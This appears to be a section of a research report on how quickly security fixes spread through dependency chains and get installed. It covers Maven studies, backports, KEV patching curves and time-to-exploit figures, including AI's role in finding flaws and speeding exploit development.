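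The tables also have a column for the first user device known to have the fix. In the 2026 table, this is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws. The other 11 show the same date as the fix, and all are in products that Microsoft, Oracle, Apple and Google send straight to users. The 2025 table has a rare measured gap between a Samsung fix on 7 October and its arrival on a Galaxy S24 Ultra phone on 28 October.

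### Direct and transitive dependencies

Most software depends on packages, which are code that others publish for reuse. A program's direct dependencies are the packages its developers chose, and its transitive dependencies are the other packages those need. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* examined about 4.1 million releases in the main store of Java packages. Only 1 per cent had a known flaw of their own, but another 46.8 per cent inherited one from a dependency.

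Developers often pin a dependency, meaning they specify the exact version to use. This keeps a program stable because the dependency doesn't change until they update it, but it also keeps out fixes.

Suppose albumweb, an invented photo-album program, uses a package called thumbkit to make previews, and thumbkit uses libmoth to open images. Albumweb and thumbkit each pin the version of the package they use. A fix to libmoth then spreads in the following steps.

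| Day | Event | libmoth version inside albumweb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | libmoth releases 2.4.1, with the fix | 2.4.0, vulnerable |
| 25 | thumbkit's maintainer notices and begins testing | 2.4.0, vulnerable |
| 40 | thumbkit releases a version that pins libmoth 2.4.1 | 2.4.0, vulnerable |
| 75 | albumweb's developers do their quarterly review | 2.4.0, vulnerable |
| 90 | albumweb releases a version with the new thumbkit | 2.4.1, fixed |

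thumbkit took 40 days and albumweb took 50, and neither was especially slow. But albumweb could not get the fix through thumbkit until thumbkit had moved, so its users waited 90 days. A package that builds on albumweb would start its own wait on day 90.

If thumbkit's maintainer had abandoned the project, the fix would never have arrived by this route. If each package independently has a 90 per cent chance of eventually updating, a fix passes through n packages with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 per cent for two, 59 per cent for five and 35 per cent for ten.

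albumweb's developers could have skipped the wait by requiring libmoth 2.4.1 themselves, overriding thumbkit's choice. They would first have to know that libmoth was in their program at all. In Maven, the system that manages many Java packages, an override of this kind also helps only the project that makes it, and packages further along do not inherit it.

### What the Maven studies measured

*Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) mapped 541,753 Java libraries, the dependencies between their versions, and 1,861 known flaws. The researchers counted a downstream library as affected if its latest version still depended on vulnerable code. When a flaw became public, it usually affected more than half of the libraries that had ever inherited it. By April 2023, 58.73 per cent of flaws still did. Only 196 flaws, which the study gives as 9.08 per cent,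 had disappeared from the latest version of every downstream library. (The percentage implies a total of about 2,160 flaws rather than 1,861. With the smaller total it would be 10.5 per cent.)

Clearing every library is a very strict test, because a single abandoned package that nobody uses can keep a flaw on the list forever and counts as much as a package inside thousands of company systems. The half-life, the time the affected share takes to halve, is more informative. For Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j, the affected share fell to 65 per cent within three months but took 308 days to halve. Fifteen months after disclosure, developers were still publishing new versions that contained the flaw. Of the affected versions published after disclosure, 94 per cent had inherited it through at least one other package.

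Log4Shell also persists outside the package store. In 2026, the cloud-security company Orca Security reported that 46.20 per cent of organisations were still exposed to it. *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps* (Williams, 2026) gives the sample as 1,079 organisations. The percentage is of organisations, not machines, and one forgotten server may be enough to expose an organisation.

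A dependency's depth is the number of links between a package and the original flaw. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* used depth to group 132,235 Java projects affected by 2,676 CVEs. It measured both cumulative time, from the original CVE to the package's first clean release, and single-level time, from the package's latest vulnerable release to its next release.

| Depth | Mean cumulative time | Median cumulative time | Mean single-level time |
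|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the flawed package) | 215 days | 65 days | 146 days |
| 1 | 429 days | 140 days | 93 days |
| 5 | 1,145 days | 676 days | 78 days |
| 10 | 2,075 days | 1,822 days | 59 days |

Each extra link added about 190 days to the mean. The researchers conclude that delays accumulate along the chain even though each package is fairly quick on its own, as in the albumweb example.

This explanation is only partly convincing. The single-level means for depths 0 to 10 add up to 915 days, less than half of 2,075. A package may have published vulnerable versions for years before the last one, and the single-level time excludes those years, which makes maintainers look faster than they were. Some packages may also have adopted the vulnerable code long after the flaw was public.

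These means seem to leave out projects that never published a clean release, just as the usual mean time to remediate leaves out cases that never closed. That would make the mean in every row too low.

### Other package stores

Fixes probably spread more slowly through Maven than through many other package systems. Maven users specify a single preferred version for about 99 per cent of their dependencies, whereas users of npm, the JavaScript package store, commonly accept a range of versions. *The Ripple Effect* cites a study by Düsing and Hermann that found that patches were adopted more slowly in Maven than in npm. According to *Out of Sight*, the same study found vulnerable dependencies in 1 per cent of libraries in NuGet, Microsoft's store for .NET packages, and in at least 29 per cent of those in Maven Central.

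*Out of Sight* describes a study by Prana and colleagues of 450 open-source projects in Python, Java and Ruby. Python projects were the slowest to upgrade and Ruby projects the fastest. *The Ripple Effect* cites research by Decan and colleagues that found flaws in indirect dependencies becoming more common in npm and fixes taking longer. All of these comparisons are several years old and predate the surge of AI-reported flaws.

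### Backports and backport gaps

Upgrading to the newest version can break existing programs, as CyberDefenders' *Backporting* notes, so projects also maintain older versions. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes how developers usually keep a separate stable branch for each old version, copy security patches into it and release corrected versions at regular intervals.

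The Linux kernel study covered six long-term branches, and developers had to add each fix separately to every affected branch, which multiplied the work. The fixes are small, with three-quarters adding nine lines or fewer. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its fix was 1,112 days on the newest branch, 6.12, and 2,677 days on the oldest, 5.4.

Przymus and colleagues conclude that newer branches get fixes sooner, but part of the difference is probably an artefact of the branches' ages. Branch 5.4 dates from 2019, so it contains mostly flaws introduced before then. Even if developers had fixed all six branches on the same day, the flaws in 5.4 would have been older on average.

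Companies that distribute other people's code have a similar workload. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari, 2025) examines Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution and other products built from open-source parts. Between 2016 and 2024, Red Hat patched a median of 5,731 components a year. Some confirmed flaws remain unpatched because the fix is difficult to backport.

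A backport gap arises when maintainers fix a flaw on the main branch, where they develop the next version, but never copy the fix to the version people are using. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed Nisimi, an Orca Security researcher who scans public projects for such gaps. Nisimi reports thousands of results, including serious flaws in popular projects. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Their change often names the GitHub advisory, so an attacker can find the gap by searching the project's history.

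Nisimi blames manual work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams rarely have time to automate copying fixes to them. Some set up a label that triggers a backport, then forget to use it or find that it doesn't work.

The interview does not say how many of the thousands of gaps maintainers have confirmed or how many fixes were waiting for the next scheduled release. Either way, users of the current version remain vulnerable.

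### What automatic updates change

Automation can remove some of the waiting between packages. If thumbkit had accepted "libmoth 2.4.0 or any later 2.x version", the next build of albumweb could have included the fix without any work by thumbkit's maintainer, though albumweb's developers would still have had to release that build.

In the 2023 Maven study, few developers used version ranges for libraries with known flaws. When they did, the newest version in the range had no known flaws in 89.94 per cent of cases. But nearly all of the successful ranges had no upper limit, so they would also have accepted a future version that broke the program.

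The researchers therefore built Ranger, a tool that replaces a pinned version with a range of versions that are both safe and compatible. They simulated what would have happened if developers had adopted its suggestions as soon as Log4Shell became public, and found that 90.32 per cent of the 11,822 affected library versions would have been clean. Changing only the packages that used Log4j directly would have cut the number of affected versions by 45.95 per cent.

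The simulation assumes that every maintainer accepts the suggestion, and it covers only one famous flaw. In a separate test, Ranger found a version range that passed the project's own tests for 160 of the 252 real projects (63.5 per cent) that still used a vulnerable version of Log4j.

Fear of breakage is a common reason for not updating. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) summarises a survey of 308 people who work on software security. Twenty-eight per cent named the risk of breaking something as a reason for delaying fixes, and 22 per cent named a lack of time. The article's author runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors.

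Updating immediately also has a risk, because attackers sometimes publish malicious versions of popular packages. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of the organisations in its data were using library versions less than a day old. Waiting a few days gives others time to spot a malicious release, but it also delays fixes for known flaws. A tool could install security fixes at once and hold back other updates, but only if maintainers label their security fixes clearly.

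Dependency chains may also be getting longer. In the OpenSSF survey, 60 per cent of respondents said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code, and 16 per cent said the opposite. Teams reviewed their transitive dependencies only about half the time.

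## How quickly organisations install fixes

After a corrected version reaches the people who run the software, a person or an automated system still has to install it. Researchers have timed this step since at least 2004. Some kinds of machine mostly get a fix within days, while for others it takes a year to reach half the machines. Part of this difference is real, and part arises because researchers counted different things and started timing at different points.

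### Company networks, 2004 to 2013

The oldest series comes from the scanner maker Qualys. *Patching Security Holes Lags as Vulnerabilities Increase* (Prince, 2009) reported that the half-life in Qualys's scans was 29.5 days, almost unchanged from 2004. Qualys admitted the comparison was difficult because the number of flaws had grown and scanning tools had matured.

Qualys's *Internet Explorer Half-life 2013* gives a half-life of 17 days for that browser and presents it as an improvement on the 30 days of 2009. The comparison probably overstates the progress, because the 2009 figure was an average over all kinds of software. Qualys's chief technology officer said in 2009 that administrators had become good at patching operating systems but were still slow with applications, so a browser that Microsoft updated together with Windows might well have beaten the average that year too.

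### Desktop computers

Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), followed individual computers instead of companies. They used reports that Symantec's security software sent from 8.4 million Windows machines between 2008 and 2012 to work out which versions of ten popular programs each machine had. They counted time from the first day a patched version appeared on any of the machines.

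The median update took 45 days to reach half the vulnerable machines. That figure excludes the 22 per cent of updates that did not reach half during the study. Only about a quarter of updates reached 95 per cent of vulnerable machines.

| Program | How it updated | Half of machines patched | 90 per cent patched | Updates that reached 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently throughout | 15 days | 246 days | 93% |
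| Firefox | Silently from August 2012 | 36 days | 179 days | 39% |
| Word | Through Microsoft Update | 79 days | 799 days | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | Silently from June 2011 | 188 days | 219 days | 13% |
| Flash Player | Silently from March 2012 | 247 days | 689 days | 5% |
| QuickTime | Prompted the user | 268 days | 997 days | 7% |

The 90 per cent column covers only the updates that reached 90 per cent of users, so Firefox's lower figure (179 days, compared with 246 for Chrome) does not mean that its users updated faster. No fix for Wireshark, a network-analysis tool that people had to update by hand, reached half of its users.

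Chrome's figures also depend heavily on how installation is measured. An earlier study by Dübendorfer and colleagues, using the version numbers that browsers send to Google's servers, found that 97 per cent of Chrome copies had the new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues found that reaching 95 per cent took 447 days. The first study counted only browsers in use, while the second included copies that sat unopened on a disk for months. Unopened copies are harder to attack, though not impossible, and Nappa and colleagues built two working attacks that used old, forgotten versions of a program.

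Shared code adds to the delay. Adobe Reader contained its own copy of the Flash library, so a flaw in Flash could need two fixes on the same computer. For one such flaw in 2011, the Reader fix started to arrive six days after the Flash fix. By the time of another that year, Reader updated itself silently but the Flash plug-in did not, so a computer could get the fix in one program and remain vulnerable through the other. Across 80 flaws shared by two programs, the gap between the two fixes ranged from zero to 118 days, with a median of 11.

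The study can overstate or understate patching. It counts a machine as patched as soon as a corrected version appears on it, even if an old copy remains elsewhere on the machine. It also cannot detect when someone removes a program, so it still counts those machines as vulnerable.

### Servers on the open internet

Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by much of the web. It let strangers read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its secret keys. The flaw affected about 1.4 million servers and was front-page news. Even so, more than half of the affected servers were still vulnerable three months later, according to measurements by Durumeric and colleagues, as summarised by Nappa and colleagues.

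That was faster than the response to an earlier OpenSSL problem. In 2008, researchers learned that Debian's version of the library had been generating predictable keys, and Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily to see whether their owners replaced the keys. Thirty per cent of the affected servers were still vulnerable after six months. Many owners seem to have replaced the weak key only when its certificate expired.

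Patching by hand also tends to come in bursts. After a 2002 flaw in OpenSSL, Rescorla saw one wave of fixes when the flaw became public and another when a worm began to exploit it. Each wave lasted about two weeks, with almost no fixes after a month. Rescorla modelled the patching as an exponential curve with a half-life of 6.3 days. That curve alone would leave 4 per cent of servers vulnerable after 30 days, but studies of manual patching have found many machines still vulnerable when a burst ends. A half-life like this therefore describes how quickly people patch if they respond to the news.

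### Flaws known to be under attack

The most recent large curves cover the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as one record and starts the clock when CISA lists the flaw. A record fixed before the listing counts as closed on day 0. The half-lives in the table are interpolated from the published shares for days 7 and 28, assuming that the same fraction of the remaining open records closes each day in between.

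| Year to October | Records | Open at day 7 | Day 28 | Day 91 | Day 182 | Day 364 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 25.8% | 18.0% | about 21 days |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 11.7% | 7.3% | about 17 days |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 5.1% | about 12 days |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 9.0% | about 17 days |

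Patching improved until 2024, then fell back to roughly its 2023 level. Qualys's explanation is that teams worked as fast as before but had more to do. The number of records rose 78 per cent in the last year, while the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days for the cases that closed.

That can't be the full explanation, because records had risen 145 per cent the year before, yet the curve improved at every milestone. Qualys may still be right, since new records may have exceeded organisations' capacity to patch only in the last year. But the newer flaws may also have been in products that are harder to patch, and the published totals do not separate the two causes.

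In the main chapters of the same document, Qualys puts the share still open 90 days after listing at 11.9 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent at day 91 in its appendix. Qualys says the two parts differ slightly because they cover different twelve-month windows, but this difference is large. The main chapters seem to count only flaws that customers eventually closed. Removing the 8.9 per cent that never closed from the appendix curve gives about 13 per cent at day 91, close to the 11.9 per cent in the main chapters. The 20.6 per cent is the better estimate of exposure.

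Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives much worse figures. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The data cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11.

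Qualys contributed to Verizon's analysis, yet its closure rate of 91 per cent is far above Verizon's 26 per cent, probably because the two figures count different units. If a company has a flaw on 50 laptops and fixes 48, Qualys counts 50 records, 96 per cent of them closed, while Verizon counts one flaw at one organisation that is not fully remediated.

Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026) cites the full Verizon report, in which the share of KEV flaws that organisations had not fixed at all grew from 12 to 16 per cent. The share they had only partly fixed must then have grown from 50 to 58 per cent.

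The 43-day figure must also be a median of the cases that organisations finished. It measures how long they took to fix the last machine, so it is not comparable with a half-life.

### Which figures can be compared

| Measurement | What it counts | Clock starts | Half-life | Still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, 2009 | Flaws on customers' machines | Not stated | 30 days | Not stated |
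| Qualys, Internet Explorer, 2013 | The same, for one browser | Not stated | 17 days | Not stated |
| Nappa and colleagues, 2008–2012 | Programs on Windows PCs | First patched version seen | 45 days | Over 5% for about three-quarters of updates |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Servers that internet scans could reach | Disclosure | Over three months | Over 50% at three months |
| Cyentia, company records | Flaws on active company machines | Probably detection | About a month | 16% after a year |
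| Log4Shell | Java libraries, not installations | Disclosure | 308 days | Not stated |
| Qualys, KEV flaws, 2025 | One flaw on one machine | KEV listing | About 17 days | 9.0% at day 364 |
| Verizon, KEV flaws, 2025 | One flaw in one organisation, most likely | Detection | None within the year | 74% not fully fixed |

Comparisons between figures in the same row are fairly safe. Qualys's KEV figures are comparable across all four years except the first, when the catalogue was new. Verizon's two years are also comparable, as are the ten programs in the Windows study.

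The 2009 Qualys figure and the Cyentia figure are the most comparable in the table. Both cover all sorts of flaws on company machines, and both are about a month. KEV flaws are the ones companies have most reason to fix quickly. CISA also lists a flaw only after attackers have used it, so customers have often had the fix for some time, and in 2025 they had already closed 12.1 per cent of the records before listing. The 17-day figure for KEV flaws therefore does not show that companies have become nearly twice as fast since 2009.

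The 308-day figure for Log4Shell isn't comparable with the others, because it describes Java libraries. The figure of 46.20 per cent for organisations still exposed to Log4Shell in 2026 has the same weakness as Verizon's 26 per cent.

Averages over products can mislead in a similar way. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category, more than half the affected machines were unremediated, with development tools the worst. If each category's figure averages over flaws, a flaw in a rare product on a few hundred machines counts as much as one in a browser on millions, which would explain much of the gap between these figures and Qualys's 9 per cent.

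### Why some machines get fixes sooner

#### Automatic updates

Microsoft's decision to turn on automatic updates by default is the clearest example of faster patching. Before the change, fewer than 5 per cent of Windows users were fully up to date. Afterwards, Gkantsidis and colleagues found that 90 per cent were, and that 80 per cent received a new patch within 24 hours. Their study covered 300 million users of Windows Update and left out machines with the service switched off, but there could not plausibly be enough of those to explain such a large difference.

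In the Windows study, Nappa and colleagues found that the median time for a fix to reach half the machines was 27 days for versions with silent updates and 41 days for the rest. The median for all users was 45 days. A pooled median cannot exceed the medians of both its parts, so the three figures must come from somewhat different sets of updates, and the ratio of about 1.5 between 41 and 27 days is only rough.

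Counted from detection, between 58 and 63 per cent of KEV records were still open after a week in each of the four years. Abbasi, of Qualys, repeats Verizon's suggestion that this may be a "speed of light" for remediation, an upper limit on how fast organisations can patch. As he says, the limit applies to processes that wait for human approval. Many years ago, Windows Update updated a larger share of ordinary people's computers within a day. Qualys sells automated remediation, so it has an interest in saying that human approval is the constraint, but the evidence on automatic updates supports the claim.

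#### The kind of machine

Cyentia, in research with the security company Kenna, found that organisations took 36 days to fix half the flaws on Microsoft systems and 369 days to fix half of those on network appliances. After a year, about 15 per cent of the flaws on Microsoft and Mac machines remained unfixed, and the share was far higher on Linux systems and appliances.

Qualys found the same order among 52 KEV flaws for which it had full attack histories. The median closure time for flaws on laptops and other endpoints was consistently under 14 days. It was 116 days for Veeam backup software, 125 for Oracle's WebLogic server, 231 for a flaw in F5's network equipment and 232 for one in Cisco's router software. If these medians come from closed cases, as Qualys's other closure times do, the true half-lives are longer.

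A company can update a laptop during its owner's lunch break, and a bad patch disrupts only that person's work. A firewall or main router carries everybody's traffic, and updating it usually means switching it off, so the administrator has to schedule the update for a night when the office can do without a network and plan how to go back if the new version fails. When middleware such as WebLogic is updated, somebody has to check that the programs built on it still run.

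The mean time to close a flaw on these systems is far above the median. Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular Java framework, had a median closure time of 49 days and a mean of 266 days. Even when half the machines are fixed quickly, a few servers with no clear owner can stay vulnerable for years.

Organisations do fully fix a larger share of flaws in network devices, however. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's previous report found that organisations had fully remediated about 54 per cent of the flaws in VPN servers and other equipment at the edge of the network, compared with 38 per cent of all KEV flaws that year. A company with two VPN servers has only two machines to patch, whereas one with 5,000 laptops will usually have a few sitting unused and unpatched. The edge flaws were also under heavy attack, and SecurityWeek quotes Verizon as saying that organisations had worked very hard on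 them. This suggests that organisations can patch slow-to-fix equipment faster when they treat it as an emergency.

#### Testing, and who is responsible

Businesses have long said that they delay fixes because they need to test them. Kandek, the Qualys officer quoted by Prince, proposed dividing machines into a fast pool and a slow pool, so that browsers and document readers need not wait for the testing that a database needs. Cyentia similarly recommends automatic patching wherever possible and careful manual work only where necessary.

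Testing doesn't explain every delay. Verizon also looked at security settings in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers, which can be changed without a patch. Half of the cases of missing or badly configured multi-factor login were resolved within a month, but resolving half of the cases of weak passwords and wrong permissions took almost eight months. Changing a password doesn't require taking a firewall offline, so delays that long suggest that the problem had no owner or that its owner had more pressing work.

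Severity scores are a poor guide to how quickly companies fix flaws. In Cyentia's data, companies fixed the lowest-scoring flaws fastest, and flaws with the maximum score of 10 were among the slowest to be fixed. This may have more to do with where the flaws are than with bad priorities. An automatic monthly update fixes minor and serious Windows bugs together, while a critical flaw in a storage system remains until a technician fixes it.

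#### Size and age

Small, medium and large organisations patched at similar speeds in Cyentia's comparison. Large ones have more staff but also more machines. Organisations of different sizes differed mainly in how sharply they set priorities. Large organisations had the widest gap in speed between flaws with a known exploit and flaws without one, and they put off patching flaws without a known exploit for hundreds of days.

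Differences between individual companies are much greater than differences between size groups. Some close almost everything quickly and others almost nothing.

Organisations take longest to fix software that its vendor no longer supports. Cyentia's chart of Windows versions shows the share of unfixed flaws falling steeply for current versions and staying high for unsupported ones. Vendors rarely write fixes for unsupported software, so the usual remedy is to replace the system. That might be cheap for a laptop, but a hospital scanner can depend on the one old version of Windows its manufacturer approved.

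### CISA's deadlines

In November 2021, CISA ordered US civilian federal agencies to fix each flaw in the KEV catalogue by a set date, which has usually been two or three weeks after listing. Other organisations don't have to meet these dates, but many use the catalogue to decide what to patch first.

If the same deadlines had applied to all of Qualys's customers in 2025, many would have missed them. About 55 per cent of records were still open after two weeks and 44 per cent after three, by interpolation on the curve.

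The effect on the agencies is much harder to establish, because Qualys publishes anonymous data that combines agencies with private companies. After the deadlines began, the share still open at day 28 fell from 44.6 per cent in the first year to 27.0 per cent in the third, then rose to 35.0 per cent while the deadlines were still in force. Qualys also warns that the first year is a poor baseline, because organisations were new to the catalogue.

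Flaws are also listed at around the same time as news of attacks, which would make people hurry with or without a deadline. A fair test would compare agencies with similar organisations that the order does not bind, on the same flaws and before and after November 2021. The pooled curves do not show whether the deadline helped. They do show that publishing a list and a date is not enough to get most companies' machines fixed within two weeks.

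The order may also have an effect that would not show up in a deadline measure. In 2025, Qualys's customers closed 63.7 million records before CISA listed the flaw concerned, 30 per cent more than in 2024. Companies that patch this early cannot be responding to the deadline for that flaw. Abbasi says they use scores and threat reports to guess what attackers will use next, although some of the early closures are presumably ordinary monthly updates.

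### Protecting a machine without fixing it

An administrator who can't install a fix yet can use compensating controls to make an attack harder. These include filtering out malicious requests before they reach a web server (virtual patching), isolating the machine from the rest of the network, and switching off the vulnerable feature. Qualys recommends compensating controls for infrastructure whose patches take weeks or months, but treats the patch as the definitive fix.

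A control of this kind is best counted as partial remediation. Suppose 1,000 web servers use libmoth, the invented image library. After 30 days, administrators have installed the fix on 400 and put a filter that rejects suspicious images in front of another 300. Remediation uptake is 40 per cent. The protected share is

f + s × e

where f is the share fixed, s the share that has only the filter, and e the proportion of attacks the filter stops. If the filter stops eight attacks in ten, the protected share is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 64 per cent.

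The difficulty is measuring e. Someone has to attack the server, and the result holds only for the attacks they try. A filter, like a narrow patch, may stop the original exploit but miss a variant. Controls can also disappear. A network change six months later may reconnect the isolated machine, and nobody may remember why it was separate. Qualys makes the same point about changing conditions. It says tests confirm a real danger for only a fraction of highly rated flaws once existing controls are taken into account, but it sells the testing tool and gives no figure for the fraction.

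It is safer to publish the fixed share and the protected share side by side than to merge them into one number. Existing curves account poorly for controls that protect a server without fixing the flaw. A scanner that reads version numbers will count a well-shielded server as open, unless the customer marks the flaw as "ignored", which removes it from the data.

### A realistic range

The table estimates remediation uptake for a typical serious flaw, counted from the day a fix is available for that type of system.

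| Type of system | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that update themselves | 60–95% | 75–97% | 90–99% | Chrome, Windows Update |
| Company PCs under central management | 45–65% | 65–85% | 85–95% | Cyentia's Microsoft figures, Follina |
| Desktop programs that ask the user to update | 10–25% | 25–45% | 55–80% | QuickTime, Safari |
| Servers and business software | 15–40% | 35–65% | 60–85% | Heartbleed, Debian keys, WebLogic, Spring4Shell |
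| Network devices | 5–25% | 15–35% | 45–65% | Cyentia's appliance figures, Cisco, F5 |

Most of the studies publish only two or three points on a curve, so the values between them are interpolated. For Chrome, a Weibull curve with a falling hazard (β = 0.43), drawn through the 15-day and 246-day points, gives 61 per cent patched at 30 days, 78 per cent at 90 and 93 per cent at a year. It also predicts 95 per cent at 447 days, which matches the observed figure. The 30-day, 90-day and one-year values are the low ends of the ranges in the first row because that study counted idle copies, while the high ends come from browsers in use.

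For company PCs, the low ends come from the same type of curve, drawn through Cyentia's 36-day half-life and its 15 per cent remaining after a year. The high ends come from Qualys's figures for Follina, where the average organisation went from about 400 vulnerable machines to 65 after three months and 15 after a year.

The rows for servers and network devices are based on less evidence. Their early figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and the 369-day half-life for appliances is several years old. Estimates for any one flaw can be off by more than the ranges suggest. A heavily attacked flaw in ActiveMQ, a message server, had a median closure time of 530 days in Qualys's data, which puts it well below the bottom of its row's range.

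The figures for company PCs and network devices may be too high, because they come from companies that buy scanners. The consumer figures may be too low, because the data end in 2012 and more programs now update themselves. A desktop program today is more likely to belong in the first row than the third.

Suppose libmoth runs on a million machines. Half of them have it inside apps that update themselves, 300,000 are company PCs, 150,000 are servers and 50,000 are hospital scanners that get fixes at the same rate as network devices. Weighting the rows accordingly gives between 46 and 74 per cent fixed after 30 days, 63 to 86 per cent after 90, and 82 to 94 per cent after a year. Nearly all of the early uptake comes from the self-updating apps and company PCs. The days are counted from when each group's own product includes the corrected libmoth, so these figures exclude the photo app whose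 developers forgot about their copy.

For flaws that AI systems find, the lower half of each range is the safer guess for company machines. Administrators knew that Heartbleed, Follina and the KEV flaws were famous or under attack, but most flaws found by AI have no known exploit and reach administrators among many others in a monthly list. Large companies put off installing fixes for such flaws for hundreds of days.

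## Fixes that arrive before or after the attack

A fix prevents an attack only if it is installed before the attack. In their study of Windows computers, Nappa and colleagues also used a public archive of exploit code and Symantec's data to work out when exploits for the same flaws appeared. When an exploit appeared, the median share of vulnerable machines with the fix was at most 14 per cent. All but one of the exploits that Symantec's data showed in real attacks appeared while more than half of the machines were still vulnerable.

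Those data end in 2012, but a case from 2026 looks much the same. Claude found a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing blogs and newsletters. According to Anthropic's public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, Anthropic reported the flaw on 15 February, and Ghost's developers released a patch the next day. In early May, the Chinese security company Qianxin began to see hacked Ghost sites. According to SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* (2026), it identified more than 700, including some belonging to Harvard and Oxford. One of the attackers' files had a creation date of 16 February, the day of the patch. Such dates can be faked, but this one suggests that the attackers started work as soon as the patch came out. The owners of the hacked sites had about eleven weeks to install the patch.

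### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's patch or publication and the first known attack. In Google's figures, the most widely quoted, the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average.

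The mean time from patch to attack can be negative even when most patches do not come too late. If attackers use five flaws 30 days before the patch and five others 16 days after it, the mean is −7 days, yet an administrator who patched promptly could have blocked half of the attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, therefore report zero-days and n-days separately.

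VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which is longer than CISA's KEV catalogue. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the 495 flaws added in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck concludes that attackers are getting faster, but its own counts only weakly support that.

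| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years after | 26% | 19% |

In both periods, 38 to 39 per cent of the flaws showed evidence of exploitation within a month of publication. The median fell mostly because old flaws made up a smaller part of the list. Their share would shrink even if attackers worked no faster, because the number of published CVEs rose by 45 per cent in half a year, giving attackers many more new flaws to choose from.

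Some published figures are far more alarming. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) groups flaws by year of publication and fits a curve on which the median time to exploit drops to one day in 2026. But its data stop on 1 July 2026, so a flaw published in June could enter them only if attackers had used it within 30 days. The newest group therefore contains only quick cases. Because of this censoring, the same problem as before, nobody can tell how much of the drop is real until those flaws are older.

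Even the dates of the attacks are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 590. Most of the exploitation dates were the days a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. In their first attempt, 40 per cent of the dates were when exploit code was published, not when attacks happened. After they removed bulk listings and pairs of dates they could not put in order, the patch came first for 307 flaws and the attack for 59. The 307 is probably too high, because a late listing can make an attack that came before the patch appear to have come after it.

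Faster installation cannot help the first victims of flaws that are attacked before publication. More than half of the exploited flaws at companies in Project Glasswing were of this kind, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). For the rest, installation speed matters a great deal. Moody's puts the median time to patch a known exploited flaw at 87 days, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. VulnCheck's median is close, at 80 days, but it covers a different set of flaws, so the difference between the two does not show whether fixes or attacks usually come first.

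### How a patch helps an attacker

An attacker can locate a flaw by reading its patch, as with libmoth. The attacker still has to find a way to reach the faulty lines from outside and turn the flaw into a working attack, which used to take a skilled person days or weeks.

AI shortens the time it takes to read a patch and build an exploit from it. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a framework designed to do both. A Google analyst told Greig (2026) that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare versions, patches and announcements than to look for new flaws. Google's counts fit that explanation. Attackers used 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and Google attributes the rise to fast exploitation of n-days rather than a surge in zero-days. Zero-days had stayed fairly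 steady in earlier years, at 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

VulnCheck saw no such rise. It added about 200 flaws to its list within a month of their publication in the first half of 2026, in line with its figures for 2024 and 2025. Google's count includes July and August, when disclosures peaked, which may explain part of the difference.

AI also weakens embargoes, in which a small group keeps a flaw secret while it prepares a fix. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who commented on Madhavapeddy's experience with cohttp that discovery this fast appears incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes.

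### Fourteen flaws out of 1,061

VulnCheck also combined two lists of flaws credited to AI, one from Berkeley researchers and one of its own covering Anthropic. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 per cent. VulnCheck compares this with an overall rate of 1.4 per cent and finds no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely than others to be exploited.

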